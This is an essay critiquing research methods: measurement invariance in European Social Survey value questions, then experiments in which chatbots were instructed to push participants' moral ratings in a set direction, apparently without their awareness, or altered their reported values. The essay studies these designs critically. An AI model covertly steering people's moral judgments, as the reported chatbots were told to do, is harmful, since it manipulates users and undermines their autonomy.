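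Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, cite simulations in which variances of this size did not distort the conclusions. But a variance of 0.05 allows 95 per cent of the differences to lie anywhere within about 0.44 of zero, and almost all the changes that Davidov found over two years were smaller than 0.2. Random differences partly cancel out across items, but not by much when each value has only two or three items. This leeway may be harmless for comparing countries that lie far apart but too large for detecting a small change over time.

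The same two statisticians published the alignment method in 2014. It starts from a model in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. This model fits at least as well as any stricter one, but it leaves the trait averages undetermined. The method then sets the trait averages and variances to minimize non-invariance, favoring a few large differences over many small ones.

A simplified example shows how the two approaches can disagree. Suppose that between two rounds the average answers to two universalism items, on equality and on understanding other people, rise by 0.3, while the average for the third, on caring for nature, stays the same. All loadings are 1. Any assumed change in the trait can reproduce these averages if the intercepts make up the rest:

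| Assumed change in trait | Remaining shifts in the three intercepts | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3, +0.3, 0 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| +0.2 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
| +0.3 | 0, 0, −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Approximate invariance in effect penalises the squares of the shifts, so it favours a rise of 0.2 with a small shift in every item. Alignment penalises something close to the square roots of their sizes, so it favours a rise of 0.3 with a shift in only one item. If the only change were in how people answered the first two items, the top row would be correct and both methods would be wrong.

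Both methods therefore let researchers compare averages when exact invariance fails, if the methods' assumptions about the failures are right. Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that alignment should work if fewer than 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differ, although it has also worked when half of them did. Its success depends on whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one. They advise caution about approximate invariance when the differences are large or systematic. A technology that pushed most answers in one direction would cause systematic differences.

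### What the lenient tests found

Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, applied the exact and approximate tests to 15 countries in the six rounds from 2002 to 2012, or 90 combinations of country and round. They chose universalism because it has three items. They could compare only 37 of the 90 combinations under the exact test, even with one intercept free to vary, and 73 under the approximate test.

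The choice of method also changed the results for individual countries. Simple scores show universalism rising considerably in Poland between 2002 and 2012, but the approximate model shows no difference. In Ireland the simple scores are flat, while the approximate model shows a slight rise. Zercher and colleagues trust the approximate model because it was the only one that fitted all 73 combinations acceptably. But it barely passed, with a fit measure of 0.052, which should be near 0.5 and has to exceed 0.05. This result gives reason to doubt that universalism rose in Poland, but it isn't strong evidence that it stayed the same.

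*Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) extended the approximate test to all four higher-order groups of values, again with 15 countries and six rounds. It reports a sample of 274,447, although Zercher and colleagues count 173,071 people for 15 countries over the same rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round, while self-transcendence and conservation passed only in some of the countries.

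These tests compared countries, so they provide little evidence about whether the questions kept their meaning over time. Based on them, a researcher could more confidently compare countries that adopted AI quickly with those that adopted it slowly on ambition and independence than on concern for others or respect for tradition.

A more lenient test will find more invariance. Researchers tested a 57-item revision of the questionnaire, which has since been used in an AI experiment. In the same data from eight countries, 10 of 19 narrower values passed the exact test and all 19 passed the approximate one. The higher figure is reassuring only if the differences that the approximate test tolerates are unimportant.

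### Whether failed invariance rules out comparison

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance* that the tests themselves are misleading. In their view, tests often fail because of the arithmetic of answer scales with fixed ends, not because people in different cultures understand the questions differently. Ronald Inglehart, whose item about rising prices was so sensitive to inflation, was a co-author.

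If half of a country agrees with each of two yes-or-no items, the covariance between the items can be as high as 0.25. If 95 per cent of another country agrees with each, the covariance can't exceed 0.05, because so few people disagree. The items will seem more weakly related in the second country even if everyone in both countries understands them in the same way.

Welzel and colleagues also found that failed invariance did not affect how well an index of values related to the other things theory links it to, and they would judge an index by these relationships. They treat the items as formative indicators, parts that make up the index, so the items need not go together in the same way everywhere.

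Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as sums of their parts. They point out that factor models for ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. They also find Welzel's alternative circular, because comparing an index's relationships with other variables across countries already assumes that the index is comparable. In two of their examples, violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

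In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position. They agree that a narrow use of factor models can mislead when the data violate the models' assumptions. But they argue that a bias such as a tendency to agree with everything can itself produce the relationships a theory predicts, so finding those relationships does not show that an index is free of bias.

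In their answer, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel's team restates the claim more precisely, saying that the standard signs of non-invariance are inconclusive when groups have very different averages. *The Mismeasure of Culture* goes further, arguing that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparing societies. The tests grew out of concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where a biased item can deny someone a place. The paper even argues that plain non-invariance is preferable to approximate or partial invariance. It recommends deciding in advance what a comparison is for and separating real cultural differences from bias in the method.

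Welzel argues persuasively that a failed test does not always mean people understood the questions differently. But the argument applies best to countries with very different averages, and averages within one country usually move little between rounds. It therefore gives less reason to disregard a failure over time, which is the kind that matters for AI.

Correlations with other variables are also a poor check on whether a change in the average reflects a change in values. If everyone in the 2024 round rated achievement half a point higher because "successful" had taken on a weaker meaning, achievement would still correlate with income and age as it did before. An analyst who looked only at those correlations could wrongly conclude that people had become more ambitious.

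### Why the survey could not single out AI

Even if the questions had worked perfectly for 22 years, the simplest analysis, comparing AI users with non-users, could mislead because people choose whether to use AI. People who like novelty probably try new technology sooner, so users could already have been more open to change before they started using AI.

Following the gap between users and non-users from round to round doesn't solve this, because the groups change. Imagine that 20 per cent of a country uses AI at first and 60 per cent does two years later. Nobody's values change, and the people who take up AI in between are more open to change than the remaining non-users but less so than the early users:

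| | Average openness, first round | Average openness, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Non-users | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Whole country | 4.28 | 4.28 |

The only change is that some people moved from one group to the other, which makes openness appear to have fallen in both groups, and faster among users.

Comparing whole countries between rounds avoids this problem, but the results also include the effects of everything else that happened in that time, such as the pandemic, war and inflation that complicated the Latvian survey. Any of these could affect how much people value security. Populations also change through births, deaths and migration.

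Any effect of AI might be small by comparison. If AI raised a value by 0.1 among the half of the population that uses it, the national average would rise by 0.05. With about 1,800 respondents per round and a standard deviation of one point, chance can produce a difference of 0.065 between two rounds. Pooling 15 countries reduces this sampling error to under 0.02, but it doesn't remove the effects of the pandemic. In Davidov's data, some values moved by more than 0.15 in two years, long before chatbots existed.

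A shared change in language would be harder still to detect. One self-direction item describes a man who thinks it is important to come up with new ideas and be creative. If software that produces pictures and stories on request changes what people count as creative, it may do so for everybody, including people who have never used it. Users and non-users would differ no more than before. Answers would differ between the two rounds, but this might reflect a change in what the word means to people or in how much they value creativity. If the change affected all the items for a value in proportion to their loadings, an invariance test would miss it too. Averages that stay flat can be just as misleading, a problem familiar from surveys of happiness.

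### A new questionnaire from 2025

The ESS has also now broken the long series. It switched to 20 new items in its twelfth round, in 2025–26, according to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025). All but one of the items have one sentence instead of two, and the wording is gender-neutral. People now fill in the questionnaire themselves, online or on paper, instead of answering an interviewer.

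The new items are probably better, for instance because they no longer combine respect and obedience in one question. But Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare the old and new scores directly. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but they could not check this before the new data came in. Removing the interviewer may also affect comparability. Leitgöb and colleagues report experiments in which invariance failed between interviews and self-completed questionnaires, although it held in two studies without random assignment.

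The old questionnaire was used in only one round after the release of ChatGPT. Any difference between that round and the next could come from two more years of AI, the new wording, or the new way of answering. Giving both versions to randomly chosen halves of the same sample would help link the two series.

Tests of the new questions also showed that people's circumstances can affect their answers about values. In interviews with 21 people in Germany, some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as the person they had been before the war or as the person they were now. The revised introduction to the questions includes the word "now". This makes the question clearer, but it may also make the answers more sensitive to what is happening in people's lives at the time.

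### A panel with staggered access

A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, would remove the problem of people moving between groups, because researchers could compare each person with her earlier self. Some panels already measure Schwartz's values. The German Socio-Economic Panel added the new 20-item scale in 2025. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure eight of the ten values from an older set of questions in the Dutch LISS panel, which began well before chatbots. But panel members still decide when to start using AI, and someone may start because she has changed jobs, and the new job could also change her values.

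Staggered access would deal with this. Researchers could recruit 3,000 panel members who have no paid AI subscription, measure their values, and give a subscription to a randomly chosen third in January, another third in July and the last third the following January. In June they would compare the first third with everyone still waiting, and in December the first two thirds with the last. An election or a rise in prices would affect all three groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. Researchers should compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the subscription, because those who use it most are again self-selected.

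Many people in the waiting groups would use free chatbots, so this experiment would measure the effect of better access to AI, not of AI as a whole. The June comparison would be likely to detect an effect only if it were at least about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the size of the canvassing effect after one week. The subscribers might also start judging themselves by a new standard, as the Air Force participants may have done.

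Randomly assigning individuals would also fail to reveal a change in language that reaches the whole country. Giving whole towns access to the AI at different times would capture changes that spread among neighbours, but not those that spread through national media.

To detect changes in language, researchers could ask people what the words mean to them. Leitgöb and colleagues describe web probing, in which an online survey follows a question with an open one about how the respondent understood it. In one such study of 3,695 people in six countries, respondents in Canada and the United States associated "civil disobedience" with violence, while those in the other four countries did not. If every round of a survey asked what people had in mind when they read "creative" or "successful", researchers could see whether the meaning was drifting among both users and non-users.

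## A chatbot told to move moral ratings

National surveys cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences, but in an experiment researchers decide who talks to a chatbot and what about. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants rated how immoral everyday acts were, had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot after each rating, and rated the acts again immediately afterwards and two weeks later. They conclude that the conversations changed participants' moral values and that the effect lasted and grew stronger.

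People in a pilot study had found the eight scenarios moderately immoral. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated the act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and also rated how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with the chatbot, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and gave both ratings again.

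In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change her view of the scenario. It argued for a more lenient view if she had rated the act above 5 and a stricter one if she had rated it below 5. If she had rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, which served as controls, the same language model chatted about something neutral, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again online.

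| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages are for the 26 people who came back and had at least one conversation of each kind. The changes from the first rating were statistically significant in both directions, and the control ratings did not change significantly. Among all 47 who came back, the average rating in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

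### A chatbot that knew the answer it had to change

The canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments tried to change voters' attitudes, and a separate survey measured the result. In the Hong Kong study, the chatbot received the participant's rating and instructions to "attempt to push their final rating in a specified direction", so it was trying to change the measurement itself.

A tutor who has seen the exam is in a similar position. If her pupil does better on a question they rehearsed, he may understand the subject better or may have learned only that answer. A new question on the same subject would help show which.

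The instructions barred the chatbot from telling participants to change their rating and told it to get them to think the case through. It was to raise considerations such as irreversible harm when arguing for a stricter view, and things like the pressure someone was under or the chance to put things right when arguing for a more lenient one. A participant who finds the manager less blameworthy after hearing that he may have been under pressure has changed her mind for a reason.

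But the instructions also told the chatbot to offer comparisons. Someone who has just compared the promotion with much worse abuses of power may lower her rating from 7 to 6 without changing her opinion of the manager. That would be recalibration, and it would violate the exclusion restriction.

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the ratings can't support a claim that large. Values in Schwartz's sense hold across situations. For about half the participants, the chatbot argued for strictness on one scenario and leniency on another within the same hour, so it would be odd to call the result a change in how strict they are. A narrower value could still have changed. Three of the eight scenarios concern favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes a case although he is friends with the defendant, and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. If a conversation about the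 manager made someone care less about impartiality, that person should also have become more lenient about the player, even without discussing him. Teng and colleagues could check this in their existing data, although there would be few suitable pairs.

### The punishment ratings

The chatbot had no instructions about punishment, so the second rating gives some idea of whether the effect went beyond its target. For the same 26 people, the average changes from the first rating were as follows:

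| | Immorality | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter, just after | +1.25 | +0.71 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | +1.48 | +1.02 |
| More lenient, just after | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | −0.53 | −0.29 |

All four immorality changes were statistically significant, but the only significant punishment change was the rise of 1.02. In a separate analysis that combined both directions, the chatbot had a modest effect on punishment just after the conversation (p = 0.026) and no detectable effect two weeks later (p = 0.624).

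The chatbot may have moved the rating it was told to move and little else. Teng and colleagues mention that their instructions targeted immorality and not punishment. They also suggest that punishment is a distinct judgment, which people build on earlier judgments about wrongdoing and blame. This is plausible, because most of us can think it quite wrong for a man to tell his wife loudly that her dinner tastes awful (another of the scenarios) without wanting anyone to punish him. A real but narrow change of view is also possible. A participant may have come to see the manager's motives more kindly and still think that the company should discipline him.

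The results don't clearly favour any of these, partly because it isn't certain that punishment responded less than it should have. We can roughly apply Fu and Green's check of whether a treatment moves two measures in the expected proportion. Before the conversations, the acts that participants rated above 5 scored 4.3 points higher on immorality than those they rated below 5, and 3.3 points higher on punishment, or about 0.76 points of punishment for each point of immorality. If the chatbot had changed an underlying judgment that drives both ratings, a rise of 1.25 in immorality should have come with a rise of about 0.95 in punishment, and a fall of 0.39 with a fall of about 0.30. Punishment ratings actually rose by 0.71 and fell by 0.17. Both changes are smaller than expected, but with 26 people the shortfall could easily be noise.

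A significant change in one rating and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ. To support the claim that the effect was specific to immorality, the researchers would have to test that difference directly.

### How much regression to the mean would produce

The design creates a more serious problem for the claim that the effect lasted. The chatbot argued for leniency only when the first rating was high and for strictness only when it was low. Regression to the mean would move later ratings in the same direction even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

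If the first and last ratings have the same average and spread, the expected size of this effect is easy to calculate:

expected later rating = overall mean + retest correlation × (first rating − overall mean)

The retest correlation measures how well people's ratings on one occasion predict their ratings on the next. The overall mean of the first ratings was 6.06 among the people who came back. With an assumed retest correlation of 0.7, the two groups of ratings should end up at:

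6.06 + 0.7 × (7.49 − 6.06) = 7.06

6.06 + 0.7 × (3.19 − 6.06) = 4.05

The actual averages after two weeks were 6.97 and 4.67. On these assumptions, regression to the mean alone would produce about four-fifths of the fall and nearly three-fifths of the rise.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for moral judgments. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them in Britain, about six dilemmas that involved sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. Correlations between the two rounds ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, with an overall correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed within the week, and one in seven crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again the following week, so these were mostly not lasting changes of mind.

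The Hong Kong scenarios are less dramatic, and the interval was two weeks, so the correct correlation could be higher or lower. With a correlation of 0.63, regression to the mean would account for the whole fall in the lenient condition. The rise in the stricter condition is harder to explain this way, because the correlation would have to be as low as 0.48.

The result also depends on which mean we use. The 26 people in the table had all rated at least one act at 5 or below, so their average was probably lower than 6.06. If we use 5.40, the average for their control scenarios, regression predicts ratings of 6.87 and 3.86, which would account for more than the whole fall but less than half of the rise. So the evidence for a lasting effect is better for strictness than for leniency, though it comes from fewer people.

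Yu and Chen (2015) showed in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* that a design like this can make people appear influenced when they weren't. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the researchers told them that other students' average rating was on the screen but invisible. The computer had set these averages above or below each student's own rating. Because the scale has a top, high ratings were more likely to be paired with a lower average. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again, and their ratings had moved towards the averages they had never seen. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared.

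Such effects can be real. In Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, one group of women saw the supposed ratings of others and a second group did not. Both groups appeared to conform, but the first group did so more. The difference between the groups was real influence, and the rest was regression toward the mean. Schnuerch and colleagues then used the second group to estimate how far a rating of a given height moves on its own, and subtracted this from each change in the first group.

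### What the matched controls show

The control conversations in Hong Kong may not offer the same protection, even though the average control rating hardly moved. That average combines high and low first ratings, and when the high ones fall and the low ones rise, the changes cancel out.

The paper's general persuasion index has the same weakness. It measures each change as a share of the first rating. In the persuasion condition, a change is positive if it goes the chatbot's way, while in the control condition every rise is positive and every fall is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone rates two acts 8 and 4, then rates them 7 and 5 two weeks later, and that no chatbot has influenced her. If these were persuasion scenarios and the chatbot had argued for both changes, the changes would score 0.125 and 0.25, an average of 0.19. If these were control scenarios, they would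 score −0.125 and 0.25, an average of 0.06. The same answers produce a gap of about 0.13, which is also the gap that Teng and colleagues report after two weeks (0.158 against 0.030).

They recognised the problem, and in a supplementary analysis they split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. From the first rating to the second, persuaded ratings changed more than matched control ratings in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). The control ratings did not change significantly in those few minutes. This is good evidence that the conversations immediately affected the ratings.

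The analysis then compares the second rating with the third. Over the two weeks, the high-starting controls fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. For the low-starting ratings, the same comparison was not significant (p = 0.120), although the controls again moved towards the middle.

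To find out whether a gap remained after two weeks, a researcher would have to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the same change in matched controls. The paper does not report that comparison, so the persuasion could have worn off completely without the averages showing it. Right after a conversation, people still remember their first answer, so regression to the mean has little effect and most of the change comes from the chatbot. Two weeks later, they have probably forgotten that answer, and regression alone might bring the average in the lenient condition to about 7. If the chatbot's influence faded over the same period, regression would have replaced it as the cause of the change while the average stayed almost level.

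The claim that the effect grew stronger seems to come from a mistake. It relies on Cohen's d, which divides an average change by the standard deviation of the changes or ratings. For the stricter condition, the paper gives a d of 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later. With 26 people, effects that large would produce far smaller p-values than the reported 0.001 and 0.008. The p-values would fit if 1.58 and 2.27 were the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes of 1.25 / 1.58 = 0.79 and 1.48 / 2.27 = 0.65. The same correction gives 0.54 and 0.51 for leniency. On this reading, the standardised effects became slightly smaller. The paper also reports no significant difference between the second and third ratings when compared directly.

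Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to a group's ratings fades within about three days. But that experiment used ratings of faces, and according to Yu and Chen it controlled for regression. The effect Teng and colleagues found may be partly regression, which would make it seem to last longer than an effect with regression removed.

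### Rating the same act again after five minutes

Regression explains little of the immediate change, because people's answers are very consistent over a few minutes. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and asked again in the same session. In the control group, where people only recorded a short statement of their own views in between, the two answers correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, the earlier formula gives average Hong Kong ratings of 7.41 and 3.36 just after the conversation. The actual averages were 7.10 and 4.44.

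But the correlation of 0.94 may overstate how stable opinions are. A person who remembers choosing 7 a few minutes ago may choose 7 again to avoid seeming fickle or having to think about the question again. In the persuasion rounds, repeating an earlier answer in this way would hide part of a real change.

Other expectations work in the opposite direction. A participant rates an act, spends five minutes discussing reasons to see it differently, and then gets the same question again. She may conclude that the researchers want to know whether the conversation made a difference, and move her rating a point to be cooperative or to seem open-minded. The control rounds can't remove this effect because a chat about cats and dogs gives participants no reason to think their view of the manager should have changed.

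Participants had some privacy because the experimenter did not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and told them so. This probably made it easier to speak frankly, but participants who wanted to be helpful could still give the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

At the two-week follow-up, participants answered online with no chatbot present, and a polite adjustment is less likely to last that long. Some may have remembered their second rating and repeated it, but a difference from properly matched controls at that point would be much stronger evidence of a changed judgment than anything measured on the day of the conversation.

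### Liking a chatbot and noticing what it is doing

If participants did not know the chatbot was trying to influence them, they would have had less reason to adjust their answers to please anyone. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt.

That inference is weak, because people can like someone who is openly trying to persuade them. It is also unclear what participants meant when they called a chatbot convincing after a chat about pets. With 53 people and no equivalence test, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two chatbots seemed alike.

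Ratings of how persuasive a chatbot is don't track its influence very well either. Frantzi and colleagues had a chatbot argue that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far. Compared with the control group, arguing "not far enough" moved opinions by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale, and arguing "too far" moved them by 0.38 points the other way. Participants rated the chatbot about equally persuasive in both cases.

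A direct question about the chatbot's purpose would be more informative. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured awareness of a persuasion attempt separately from warmth towards the chatbot. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Those who saw its persuasive instructions beforehand were clearly more aware of the attempt than those who saw only a label saying the content was AI-generated, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, but their warmth was only 5 points lower out of 100. A study of 53 people that measured only liking could easily miss a difference of that size.

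Seeing the instructions also roughly halved the change in attitudes, to 6.3 points out of 100. This may be because people argued back more, or because they no longer wanted to give the answer the chatbot was arguing for. Knowing a chatbot's aim does not always weaken its effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much whether or not people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds.

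### Questions and controls that would settle it

The simplest improvement would be to choose the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating. Regression would then affect both groups equally, so it could not produce a difference between them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 124 people and 20 moral dilemmas. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks after the conversations, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in how much their judgments relied on rules and by 0.73 in how much they relied on consequences. The paper also compares the last answers directly with the first.

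This makes some kind of lasting effect considerably more plausible. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed, so they may have remembered the chatbot's answers.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about 11 policies that the chatbot had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation. They report that the rule-based chatbot indirectly reduced agreement with ten of the policies by making people's moral judgments more rule-based. An indirect effect is the chatbot's effect on the dilemma answers multiplied by the relation between those answers and policy views. That relation may exist without the chatbot, because people who dislike breaking moral rules may also dislike compulsory organ donation. The indirect effect could then be significant even if the chatbot had changed only the answers to the dilemmas. Comparing the groups'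 average support for each policy is a better test.

If the direction has to depend on the first rating, as when the aim is to correct a false belief, the controls need equally extreme first ratings. Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100, then randomly assigned them to discuss the theory or an unrelated topic. One of the unrelated topics was cats and dogs, as in Hong Kong, but here both groups started at a similarly high level, so they should have regressed to the mean by the same amount.

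A third group should discuss the scenario with a chatbot that takes no side, because five minutes of thinking about an act might change a judgment without any persuasion. Some people in every group should skip the first rating, so that they have no earlier answer to stick to or depart from and the chatbot has no rating to target. With random assignment, researchers can compare the groups' later ratings without knowing each person's initial rating.

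New questions would show how far a change extends. After a conversation that defended the manager, different kinds of change should leave different patterns:

| Question two weeks later | Only the rating moved | View of this act changed | A broader value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How immoral was the promotion? | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient |
| Should the company reverse the promotion? | No change | More lenient | More lenient |
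| How immoral is the player who passes only to friends? | No change | No change | More lenient |
| How immoral is the teacher who hits a student? | No change | No change | No change |

The teacher's act is an anchor item. If its ratings also fell, the participants may have started to use the whole scale differently, or become more lenient about everything. The chatbot must have no information about the new questions, and it would help to ask them in a survey with no visible connection to the experiment, as in the canvassing study.

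Researchers could also observe what people do, for example whether they sign a petition against favouritism in hiring. A null result would be hard to interpret, because a participant might really have come to think better of the manager and still sign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Conversations that relied on information were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign petitions.

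## A chatbot as thinking partner and a values questionnaire

The Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to change one particular answer, but when people talk through a decision with an ordinary chatbot, nobody has told it what they should conclude. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether such a conversation still changes what people report as important to them.

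In a session of about half an hour, the 200 participants, all adults in the United States, considered three dilemmas adapted from real Reddit posts. After reading each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. Each dilemma set a personal interest against obligations to other people. In one, the person could take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the city that they and their partner preferred. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away, although he paid half of his family's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

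Only the second round differed between groups. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the third round.

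The main outcome was personal focus, meaning how much more importance people give to values that serve their own interests (openness to change and self-enhancement) than to values that govern their relations with others (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the control group, it rose by 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.51 standard deviations) after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. After the next dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

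This experiment is cleaner than the Hong Kong one. The chatbots had no access to anyone's earlier answers, so regression to the mean should have affected all four groups alike. Participants believed the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and nothing in the conversations suggested what answer the researchers might want.

The effect also faded quickly, during a third round that took people about six minutes, including the questionnaire. The chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 in that round, while the control group's rose by 0.11. By a rough calculation from the published averages, all four groups ended the session about 0.2 to 0.3 points above their first scores. So the gap closed partly because the control group caught up. Advising three people in a row about their own interests may have a similar effect without a chatbot. Each of the final differences also has a margin of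 error of about 0.26, so a small remaining effect would be hard to detect.

### From nineteen ratings to one score

The questionnaire was the PVQ-RR, the 57-item revision of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has three items for each of the 19 narrow values into which Schwartz later divided his original ten. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each item is a single sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents again rate how similar they are to the person on a six-point scale, where 6 is most similar. Four of the six points express some degree of similarity, because people tend to think it desirable to find values important.

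Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. If one person rates every item 5 and another rates every item 3, neither has put any value above the others, so their priorities are the same. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's reason for correcting this, which is that trade-offs between values influence what people do, so researchers should measure relative importance. The correction is called centring. Rahman and colleagues calculated the scores for each round as follows:

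1. They averaged a person's ratings within each of the four groups of values. Openness to change had four items, self-enhancement three, and conservation and self-transcendence five each.
2. They averaged all 19 ratings from that round. These include one item on saving face and one on humility, which lie between groups and count only towards this overall mean.
3. They subtracted the overall mean from each of the four group scores.
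4. They combined the centred scores into one number:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Centring can make a score fall even though the person has raised her ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers and only one item per group, that a woman's ratings all go up. (Real ratings are whole numbers, so these could be averages over several items.)

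| | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Conservation | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 5.0 | 5.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Mean of all ratings | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Her rating for self-transcendence, or concern for others, rose by 0.2, but her mean rating rose by 0.4, so her centred score for self-transcendence fell by 0.2. A researcher who saw only the centred scores might report that she now cared less about other people, even though she had said that she cared slightly more. An accurate report would say that concern for others now stood out less among her values.

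Something similar happened in the experiment. Centred self-transcendence fell after the conversations, but the raw scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.20, while people's mean ratings rose by 0.07 to 0.26. Rahman and colleagues report this and conclude that participants did not describe a comparable decline in their concern for others. That seems right, although a fall of 0.20 is not negligible compared with a main effect of 0.31 to 0.43. The clearest change was in self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power and whose centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 compared with the control group.

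The rise in self-enhancement may have caused part of the apparent fall in the other values. If the three self-enhancement ratings each go up by 0.7 and the other 16 stay the same, the overall mean rises by 3 × 0.7 / 19, or 0.11, and the other 16 centred scores each fall by 0.11. The mean that researchers subtract to correct for differences in how people use the scale therefore includes some of the change they are trying to measure.

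None of this affects the main result. The formula for personal focus subtracts one average from another, and both contain the same overall mean, so it cancels. In the invented example, with equal weights, personal focus goes from −1.0 to −0.8 whether we use the raw or the centred ratings. If the conversation had only made people rate everything half a point higher, personal focus would not have changed. This rules out that simple form of recalibration, but the change could still reflect a new standard for judging success or power in particular.

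It is also unclear whether a higher mean rating reflects only how people use the scale. Borg and Bardi suggest that people who give high ratings overall may be more guided by values in general. In a European sample of 54,673 people, the mean rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. These correlations are modest, and cheerful people may give high ratings to everything. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre the ratings, but consider it premature to discard the mean routinely. In the chatbot experiment, a rise of up to 0.26 in the mean could reflect looser use of the scale or a feeling, after a thoughtful conversation, that many things matter.

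### Three forms of one questionnaire

People who see the same 57 items three times in half an hour will remember some of their answers. Rahman and colleagues therefore split the questionnaire into three 19-item forms, each with one item per narrow value, and gave participants a different form in each round. This works only if the forms are interchangeable, which earlier tests of the full questionnaire could not show.

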